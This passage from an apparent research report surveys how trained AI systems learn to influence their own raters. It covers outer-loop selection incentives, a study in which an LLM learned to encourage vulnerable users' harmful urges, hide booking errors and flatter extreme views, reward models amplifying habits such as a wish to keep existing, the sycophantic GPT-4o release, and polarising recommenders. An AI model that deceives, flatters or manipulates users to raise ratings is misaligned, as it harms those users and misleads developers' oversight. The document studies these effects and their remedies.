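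Ordinary training passed the test. After each step, it adjusts the predictions to reduce that step's error, without accounting for any reduction in error on the next step. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it scores them all, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The ordinary updates form an inner loop, and this selection forms an outer loop around it. With PBT and a large population, the learners often failed the test, although the measure of error had not changed.

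### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The reinforcement learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a single agent plays against its own previous action. In the original game, each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
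| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current reward and subtracts a full point from the next one. Constant cooperation earns 0 per step, and constant defection earns −½. The designers set up the training to count only the current reward, so defection is the right answer in this test, even though it earns less over time. An agent that mostly cooperates has started giving up immediate reward to improve its own future situation, which the designers were trying to prevent.

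Plain learners almost always defected. Agents under PBT cooperated more often when the population was larger and selection was more frequent. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusual agent that does well by cooperating, and more frequent selection creates more chances to copy it.

One reason is that the outer loop works on a longer timescale. PBT scored agents on the last step of each interval, and an agent that had cooperated until then reached that step in a better position. To check this explanation, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with an outer loop that maximised the total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

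PBT also failed with an interval of one step, so timescale can't be the whole explanation. The other mechanism is correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it collects the better rewards in the bottom row of the table. In a group of five agents that all cooperate, each earns 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns ½, and PBT copies it over a neighbour. On the next step the copy earns ½, because the neighbour it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector earns −½ and drops to the bottom of the ranking. PBT then overwrites the original with the copy, and the cycle repeats. Defection never takes over the group, even though it earns a higher reward than cooperation would on any single step.

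Correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But an agent that mostly repeats itself defects mainly after defecting, which earns −½, and cooperates mainly after cooperating, which earns 0. The two estimates can therefore end up nearly equal. In three of five runs the agent cooperated 80 to 90% of the time, and some failures lasted through 50,000 steps.

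This proves that such failures are possible but gives little evidence of how common they are. In a larger set of runs, 10 of 30 failed, and only after Krueger and colleagues had given the agent an artificial memory of a bad defection and started it in the cooperative state. Without that preparation, the agent always learned to defect.

A similar mechanism can nevertheless operate with long-term users. Suppose a developer trains an assistant only on ratings of single replies, believing that this keeps its horizon short, but the raters have talked to the same assistant for months. If it flatters them today, it probably flattered them last month, and the goodwill from that earlier flattery can raise the rating of today's reply.

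### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also modelled a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation draws a reader, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the reader clicks on something according to their interests. Seeing the top article always makes that type of reader a little more interested in its topic. Their loyalty to the site rises or falls with how much the article appeals to them. The recommender can therefore raise its accuracy by changing readers' interests or by driving some readers away.

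The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. When PBT selected for accuracy among 20 such networks every ten steps, accuracy rose faster. Readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster, and the interests moved further from where they began.

Recommender networks under PBT shifted their audience more than networks without it only when their accuracy was above 60%. Below that, they shifted it less. Krueger and colleagues infer that only strong performers can pick up on the incentive. If that carries over to other systems, a developer who finds no influence in a weak early version has learned little about the version that will ship.

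The simulation is built so that recommendations change readers, so the finding is only about how much selection adds. The finding also held only when the initial audience was roughly even and the mix of readers could change faster than their individual interests.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment. When a learner makes a sacrifice to improve one copy, a rival gets the benefit after the swap. In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped the Q-learning failures.

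On the simulated news site, the technique made no clear difference to how fast or how far readers changed. The copies of the site become less alike as their audiences change, so a network that moves to a new copy gets readers it has not learned to predict. Krueger and colleagues consider the technique unsuitable there, and found that without PBT it mainly slowed learning.

Swapping is also harder to apply to an assistant with real customers. It removes the benefit of influencing a customer only if a different policy receives that customer's later ratings. A company that serves every customer with the same model has no other policy to swap in, so customers made more favorable in one conversation will go on to rate the same policy in another.

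### Language models and simulated users

The learners in these tests were tiny, and the one in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number. A language model starts out with a lot of information about how people react, so it may need far less searching to find a way of pleasing them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training.

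The researchers gave the model about 128,000 different opening situations. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training then made replies like those in the top group more likely. The researchers collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

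| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the urge |
| Help with a booking | Hearing nothing about an error that had stopped the booking | To claim success, change the subject or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | The good experience they had if they went ahead | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
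| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

No one instructed the model to do any of this. At the start it almost always behaved well, except in some of its advice about risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets wondered about selling medication from work to buy more. The trained model described the plan as a temporary loan and advised her to watch the inventory. Training on the same kind of feedback also increased problematic behaviour in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

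### Targeting the people who can be swayed

Most real users would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging theft. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into a "gameable" group, who gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and a majority who did not. Each user had a short profile, which suggested that the person was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot if they were in the gameable group, and that they were independent otherwise.

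Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges and give everyone else appropriate advice. A policy that treats everyone alike loses some reward from one group or the other, so a policy that tells them apart scores highest.

The model also learned from a clue unrelated to weakness: in a variant where gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from profiles suggesting gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. In another variant, the opening message didn't distinguish the groups, so the model could judge only from how people responded. With equal numbers in each group, 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with the others. An assistant that stays in contact until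 a delayed rating arrives would have much more conversation to learn from.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data.

Williams and colleagues then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before they could serve as good examples. They tried a plain instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm score, and a version that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter often missed this,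 even though they had shown it the failed booking and told it that hiding errors from the user was deceptive.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Standard tests would have given little warning. Scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting largely remained. General benchmarks don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour, so Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting flagged conversations from the training distribution.

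The model's written reasoning was also of limited help. When asked to reason before replying, the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. This reasoning might record how the model reached its answer, or it might be a rationalisation of what training had rewarded. These experiments can't show which.

The ratings came from prompted language models, and some of the situations were contrived. The booking tool always failed, and risky actions always turned out to be enjoyable. We therefore can't use the study to predict how often real users would teach a chatbot to manipulate them. It provides stronger evidence that a small group with exploitable feedback can be enough to teach this behavior, and that ordinary safeguards may not reveal it.

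### When the model helps to build its judge

In RLHF, developers often train the reward model on comparisons between the language model's own outputs, so the language model produces much of the training data for its own judge. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) examines what happens when good answers in that data also show an unwanted behavior.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting comparisons, the winner mentioned "AI" and the loser did not, while the reverse occurred in 0.12%. Human labellers produced a similar imbalance when they judged answers in the same way.

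Given pairs of answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79% of the time. The reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with the keyword 77% of the time, because a comparison records which answer won but not why. After reinforcement learning, the share of the model's answers containing the keyword rose from 19% to 100%.

The same thing happened for nine other habits with a simpler method, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. These habits included promoting Nike, claiming that one sex is superior, and expressing a wish to keep existing. The keyword habit also passed to models without the built-in link between quality and keyword. When Hahm and colleagues trained a fresh Qwen3-4B model against a reward model built from the skewed comparisons, its use of the keyword rose from 10% to 21%. For a fresh Llama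 model, it rose from 11% to 15%.

Replacing the judge didn't solve the problem. Four independent reward models that didn't favour the keyword still picked answers containing it, because those answers were better in other ways. Two reward models designed to resist such side effects held the keyword rate to 59% and 67%, but quality improved much less. Hahm and colleagues also looked for prompts whose answers fell into two distinct groups with different rewards. This method identified the trigger phrase, but its false positive rate of 56% is still too high for practical use.

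The researchers created the link between quality and habit themselves, and they leave open whether it would arise in normal training. The experiment shows how a reward model can learn a preference that none of its human or machine teachers held, but it doesn't show a model discovering this route by itself. The amplification disappeared when answers with and without the keyword were equally good, so developers have most reason to worry when an unwanted habit tends to accompany the best work.

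### Release testing as an outer loop

Population-based training needs variation, a score and a rule for keeping the winners. Companies that test several versions of a chatbot on users before choosing one have all three. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a case for examining whether release testing can favour versions that influence users, even when ordinary training doesn't take that influence into account.

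OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the use of user feedback both in training and in testing before release. During training, the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before release, it gave the new model to a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares randomly chosen groups using different versions. The measures included thumbs ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use.

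The A/B test and most of the offline evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy at that stage. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because users in the test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful before the A/B tests. A version known internally as HH won. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

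Whether users return the next day is a slightly delayed measure. A version can score well on it by making people feel admired or dependent, an influence that a rating of a single reply would miss. To that extent, release testing has the same structure as the outer loop in the unit tests, and here it favoured the sycophantic version.

It is less clear that testing caused the sycophancy. Choosing one of eight candidates supplies at most three bits of information, very little compared with the many updates made in training. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings directly in training, which would explain the change without any outer loop. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to the March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Two such updates in a row could result from repeated selection or from repeated training on similar feedback.

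Release testing also differs from PBT in that people make the final choice. OpenAI could have acted on its testers' objections. It has since promised to block releases over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B results look good. Such a veto interrupts the loop if someone notices the problem and the company doesn't favor the metrics over the objections again.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

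Meta has run a more deliberate outer loop. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It presents the work as a step-by-step search for higher user engagement. The main training reward came from annotators' preferences, because data on users' behaviour was too noisy to be more than a supplement. Meta then ran a week-long A/B test of each new version.

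Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them. The exception was version 12. The reward model trained on user traffic scored it above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, but the amount of use fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had over-optimised the reward model, and they now aim to keep the share of comparisons a new version wins below 65%. In this case, measuring engagement later revealed an error in the reward model's immediate scores. But high engagement could still mean either that people enjoy a character or that they find it hard to leave.

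Random assignment provides some protection in tests like these, much as context swapping does. If version 11 makes people fonder of chatting, random assignment spreads those people across the groups using versions 11 and 12, so neither version gains an advantage. But influence that takes effect within the week still counts in a version's favour. Random assignment also doesn't protect the training data, which Meta refreshes with conversations from users whom earlier versions may have changed.

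### From immediate to delayed ratings

Most of these experiments used immediate feedback. Hahm and colleagues compared answers straight after the model produced them, and the conversations in the main experiments of Williams and colleagues lasted one or two turns. Their setting with advice about risky actions comes closest to delayed evaluation. In it, the user acted between one reply and the next, and the later rating reflected how the action had gone. The model learned to change what users did because their actions affected how they felt when they gave the rating.

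Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is poor evidence that long horizons are safe. They call what they observed "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in someone's values. Their experiments show models finding and exploiting weaknesses that users already had. They did not test whether a model would learn to create a lasting weakness, which would matter more over a long delay.

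A delayed rating is designed to link an early action to its later effects on the judge, a link the outer loop created by accident in the unit tests. A short horizon then no longer hides the incentive. People may still be protected because the pattern is hard to learn, since delayed ratings are scarcer than immediate ones and are affected by many other events. A sixty-day wait allows only about six rounds of training a year if each round has to finish before the next begins. But Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour within a few rounds, though their raters were far more consistent than real customers would be.

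As of December 2026, no experiment published this year appears to train a language model on ratings people gave after a real delay, although OpenAI plans to use long-term satisfaction. Existing work uses substitutes, such as Pinterest's rewards for what users do soon after a recommendation. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* includes a reward for items that draw people into topics outside their established interests, so in that case the designers deliberately reward a change in the user.

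*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) comes closer, with an open model that learns from the delayed results of decisions in simulated businesses. The researchers restore a business to its exact state on a morning between day 60 and day 85, then let the model continue from there four times with the same history and the same future luck. Any difference in the results must come from the model's choices. But when success is rare, all four attempts may fail and leave the model nothing to learn from. The comparison would be much harder with real customers, because no one can return a person to the state they were in before the assistant spoke to them.

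## What do recommender systems show about preference shift?

Recommender systems are the nearest large-scale precedent for training on delayed ratings. They choose what people see, learn from what those people do afterwards, and serve the same people again the next day. This makes them useful for studying preference shift, which here means a change the system causes in what a person wants or likes. In simulations, recommenders learn to cause such shifts when doing so raises their scores. Field experiments with real users have found smaller and less consistent changes.

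### Why some preferences earn more engagement

A recommender trained on long-run engagement is rewarded for changing someone's tastes if the new tastes bring in more clicks. A video site with ten thousand football clips and forty about beekeeping can keep a football fan watching for longer than a beekeeping fan. People with a strong taste for one kind of content also tend to engage more than people with only mild preferences. Someone who reliably picks their favourite kind of item is easier to serve than someone who picks half at random, and Krueger and colleagues built this incentive into their toy news site.

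Ordinary engagement measures don't penalize a system for changing a person's preferences. A system that replaced a person's tastes entirely would still score well as long as the person kept clicking. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues therefore proposed in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that designers estimate the shifts a new recommender would cause before they deploy it, and train it to avoid the suspicious ones.

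### Learning how preferences move

Logs record what people clicked, never what they wanted. To get from one to the other, Carroll and colleagues represent a person's preferences at step $t$ as a vector $u_t$ and an item as a vector $x$, and take the engagement value of the item to be $u_t^\top x$. In their simulations both vectors are directions on a circle, so the value is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the exact opposite. At each step the recommender shows a slate $s_t$, a mix of items, and the person picks one with probability

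$$\mathbb{P}(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto \mathbb{P}(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta\, u_t^\top x}.$$

$\mathbb{P}(s_t = x)$ is the item's share of the slate, and $\beta$ again measures how reliable the person's choices are.

The method takes this choice rule as known and learns the rest from past interactions:

1. A neural network reads the slates a person has seen and the items they picked, and outputs a probability distribution over their next preferences.
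2. The choice rule turns that distribution, together with the next slate, into a probability for each item.
3. Training adjusts the network so that the item the person really picked becomes more probable.

To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the designers start from a user's real history and let the new recommender choose a slate. They sample the user's pick from the network's prediction, add it to the history, and repeat. Averaging many runs estimates how the new recommender would shift people's preferences. The forecast needs varied training data because a new recommender may produce histories unlike any in the logs.

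Existing users pose a further problem because an earlier recommender may already have shifted their preferences. A separate network estimates their initial preferences from their later choices, then simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. In tests, this estimate was somewhat less accurate than the plain forecast.

Inferring a preference shift from clicks depends heavily on the choice rule, which is the assumed link between taste and clicks. Without it, a change in someone's clicks could mean that their taste changed or only that the link did. Carroll and colleagues found that a moderately wrong rule did limited damage and that a larger error did more. A wrong rule also predicts clicks less accurately, so designers can at least compare candidate rules on real data.

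### Penalising departures from trusted shifts

Even if we can predict how preferences will shift, we still have to decide which shifts are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust and penalise the recommender for departing from them, so they don't have to define a bad shift. One safe shift is no change from the initial preferences $u_0$. Another, which they call the natural preference shift, is the path $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ that a person's preferences would follow if the slates were random. They use this path as a stand-in for an inaction baseline, and the choice of baseline is partly a moral question.

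The distance between the shift a policy $\pi$ causes and a safe one is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big],$$

which is how much more the person values the items they picked than they would have valued the same items after a safe shift. Subtracting this penalty for both safe shifts and rescaling gives the training objective

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} + \nu_1\, x_t^\top u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\big].$$

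The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the safe versions of the person count, and in the experiments all three terms counted equally. An item scores high only if it would please the person as they are, as they were, and as they would have become with a random feed. A final-reward objective uses only the person's preferences at the end.

The simulated users began with preferences around 130° on the circle. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that users became more predictable when their preferences were near 80°, and much more so near 270°. Under a random feed, most users drifted towards 80°. If the recommender has already moved a user to 270°, an item at 270° scores 1 against their current preferences, −0.77 against their original ones and −0.98 against preferences that had drifted to 80°, for a total of about −0.75. An item at 130° shown to a user who has not moved totals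 2.64. Under the penalty, a recommender can still change people, but it loses most of the reward for changing them into someone their earlier self would have disagreed with.

| Recommender | Value to current preferences | Value to original preferences | Value to preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
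| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender drove users to one small region of the circle and earned the most engagement. Judged by their original preferences, users would have gotten nothing from the items they ended up choosing. The short-horizon recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender did much better by both safe standards, though engagement fell by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company that depends on advertising might consider it large.

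Those figures come from training and scoring with full knowledge of how the simulated users changed, but a real designer would have only the learned model. When Carroll and colleagues trained and scored with that model alone, the penalised system still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But the unpenalised system's estimated total was 7.17, when its true total was 3.36. The overestimate was largest for the system a designer would most need to detect, so the estimates are safer for comparing two recommenders than for checking one against a fixed limit.

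### A recommender that polarises its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines user tampering as a recommender making at least one recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations couldn't change anyone's preferences. Unlike tampering with a reward function, user tampering leaves the rule "one click, one point" as the designers wrote it and changes the people who click.

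In the simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The user's chance of clicking on a post depends on its source. These chances change only when a partisan sees a post from the opposing side, which makes them more likely to click on their own side's posts from then on. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and 10% for the others. The chance of clicking can't rise above 75% for any source.

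A simple calculation shows why provoking this user increases total clicks. Suppose each right-wing post multiplies the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post by 1.1. Seven right-wing posts raise that chance to its 75% ceiling. They get 0.7 clicks on average, 2.1 fewer than seven left-wing posts would have gotten. Each later left-wing post then gets an average of 0.35 more clicks than it would have without the provocation, so the recommender makes up the loss after six more posts. Over all 30 posts, it gets about 18 clicks instead of 12.

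Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning agent on five such users, without giving it any information about polarisation. It spent roughly the first quarter of each session identifying which side the user was on. During the second quarter it showed mostly posts from the opposing side, although few users clicked on them, and for the rest of the session it showed posts from the user's own side. It used this strategy on both left-wing and right-wing users, including partisans who were not in its training data. It did not use the strategy on centrists, because nothing it did could change them.

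A simple alternative, which recommended ten posts at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept converging on the manipulative policy even though a gentler one was nearly as good. The comparison is imperfect, however, because about three of the ten random posts came from the opposing side, so the alternative also polarised people a little.

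Both simulations rest on assumed models of how people change. Carroll and colleagues adapted theirs from an economic theory in which people shift towards preferences that will suit what they expect to see. Their simulated users also had to pick something from every slate, and they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon learner would act on its incentive to shift preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans drew on research in which exposure to opposing views sometimes hardened people's opinions, but they turned this into a rule that always applies and never wears off. The simulations are good evidence that a learner will find a way to shift people if one exists and increases its reward, but field experiments are needed to test whether real people change like this.

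### Sleep reminders on a short-video platform

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, asked 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers to go to bed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses the effects. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these clips higher for a random tenth of users, stopping for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed. The campaign lasted about a week.

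The analysis covered 200,000 users. During the campaign, the boosted group spent 14.75% more time on the app at night than the control group, and eight weeks later it still spent 3.6% more. Its total use rose by 2.18% but returned to the control group's level after about six weeks.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it, and that their responses to the boosted clips supplied the missing data. The changes in people's feeds fit this account. The share of the feed devoted to games was about 3.9% larger than in the control group, both during the campaign and over the following eight weeks, while the share for books was about 2.4% smaller. Categories that celebrity fans already watched gained the most. Live-stream viewing, which the boosted feed didn't control, stayed the same.

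The researchers inferred from the feeds that the system had learned, but did not observe it updating. As they expected, the estimated effects were largest among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The main effect is also surprisingly large. Only 18% of the boosted group received a clip, so the result implies that one clip of under thirty seconds nearly doubled night use among the people who received it.

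If the explanation is right, the eight-week change was mainly in the system's model of its users. Their tastes may have stayed the same while the feed got better at matching them. A developer who measured usage two months later would see the same rise in either case, and couldn't tell whether the feed had improved or the users had changed. The developer would also count a campaign meant to get people to sleep as a success.

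### Feeds and political attitudes

Surveys measure what people think more directly than clicks do, and several randomised experiments have combined surveys with changes to real feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 US election that moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Over three months, their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

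That work was one of four papers from a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the papers showed the limits of trying to depolarise people by changing their news feeds. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) reported a similar result from a shorter experiment on Twitter. It compared a week of the algorithmic timeline with a week of the chronological one, and found that the switch changed what participants did more than what they thought.

 

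Switching an algorithm off can't reveal much, however, if its effects on people are already in place. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching the algorithm on as well as off. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned active US users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

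Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved an index of their attitudes to policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Of those who switched, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one changed the index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Party allegiance and hostility between parties did not change in either group.

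Gauthier and colleagues trace part of this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led people to follow more conservative activists, and a chronological feed still shows posts from the accounts a person follows. In terms of evaluator shaping, the algorithm changed people's circumstances, which could then keep renewing the change in their opinions. This could also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram.

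The evidence for lasting change is indirect, because nobody switched the algorithm on for a group and then off again to see whether their opinions changed back. The two groups had also chosen different feeds before the experiment, and may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The effect seems to come mostly from Republicans and independents, and it was measured on only one platform during one summer.

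*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes experiments that varied how many hostile partisan posts people saw. Less exposure lowered reported anger by about 5 points and sadness by nearly 4, and more exposure raised them by similar amounts. After the experiment, neither difference was significant. Waiting a few weeks to collect a rating would probably remove the effect of a good mood, but it might not remove the effect of an opinion that the person's surroundings keep reinforcing.

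A shift of 0.12 standard deviations is too small to notice in any one person but large enough to matter in training or release testing. If one version of an assistant raised satisfaction ratings by that much, a developer comparing it with another version would need only about 1,100 ratings of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and would probably ship the version that caused it.

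### Users who push back

The people in these simulations mostly take what they are given. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model users who notice that their opinions are drifting and click less. Leaving aside the influence of friends, a user with original opinion $x_0$ and current opinion $x_k$ who sees a recommendation $u_k$ moves to

$$x_{k+1} = \begin{cases} \alpha x_0 + \beta x_k + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,u_k & \text{after clicking,} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\alpha x_0 + \beta x_k}{\alpha+\beta} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

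The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the original opinion $x_0$ and the current opinion. Whenever the opinion moves too far from $x_0$, a reactive user's chance of clicking falls by a fixed factor. If the recommendations stay far enough from $x_0$, that chance falls towards zero and the recommender loses its direct influence.

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.3$, an original opinion of 0 and recommendations fixed at 1, a user who always clicks settles at about 0.57. If they then stop clicking, their drift from the original opinion halves at every step and is below 0.02 after five. This return is an assumption, which Mollabagher and Naghizadeh base on hedonic adaptation, the idea that people go back to a baseline after a temporary change. They require $\alpha$ to be at least as large as $\beta$, which guarantees that an isolated user who stops clicking loses at least half of the remaining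 drift at each step. Steps in the model have no defined length in real time, so a developer can't use it to work out how long to wait. Friends who keep clicking can also pass the recommender's influence on to a user who has stopped.

Users can try to steer a recommender system as well as resist it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) considers someone who wants calm music for work but can't stop listening once a favourite singer comes on. If the singer holds their attention twice as long as calm music does, they must refuse the singer more than half the time before an engagement-driven algorithm does better by recommending calm music. They give up some enjoyment now to get better recommendations later. In this model, only users who plan far enough ahead find that worthwhile, and the algorithm steers the rest. Users don't have to plan as far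 ahead if they can send a small, deliberate signal of disinterest, such as an extra click. The model holds people's interests fixed within a session, so it covers steering but not changes in taste.

These reactions help a rating taken weeks later most when contact has ended or the person has cut it back. They also depend on the person noticing that their opinion has changed, which requires comparing today's opinion with the original one. A customer who no longer remembers asking for 8K can't make that comparison.

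Resistance can also distort the ratings that a developer collects. People who dislike an assistant's influence on them may stop using it and never answer the survey, so the ratings come from those who stayed and whose preferences kept shifting. Even in the X experiment, which paid its participants, 22.7% of those told to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of the others. That gap is small and may be due to chance, but an assistant's customers aren't paid to keep answering.

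## How far can an AI change a person before the rating is given?

A recommender influences people through what it shows them. A chatbot can also argue with them, answer their objections and tell them what happened last week, and they may later rate its work. For a delayed rating, the immediate size of a change matters less than how much of it remains when the person gives the rating. Researchers have measured both, mostly for political opinions, and found that a large immediate effect often shrinks to a small one.

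### The effect of one conversation

The best evidence on current systems comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Members of the public rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Conversations with AI raised agreement by about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite debaters raised it by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight hours researching them. Professional canvassers raised it by 6.9 points.

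AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it delivers. When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. The share of false claims also had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had made things up (r = 0.05). A homeowner listening to an assistant explain why the roof leaks would probably have similar trouble telling whether the explanation is true.

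### What remains after weeks and months

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the same people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, AI had persuaded people to give an average of 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered those people another chance to donate and could no longer detect an effect.

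Most of the loss probably comes early, with slower fading afterward. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. In the longer follow-up, AI retained 14% of its effect. Almost nothing would be left after ten months if the effect kept fading at the first month's rate, halving every 20 to 24 days. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues. A five-week follow-up in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) also found that some of the effect remained, for both chatbots and human persuasion.

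The earlier example of a single push worth 4 points assumed a half-life of 90 days. At the rate of decay measured over the first month, only 1.4 to 1.7 points would remain on day 30, well below the 3 the agent needs. If the agent has no further contact with the person, waiting a month before collecting the rating may therefore be enough to remove the benefit of persuading them.

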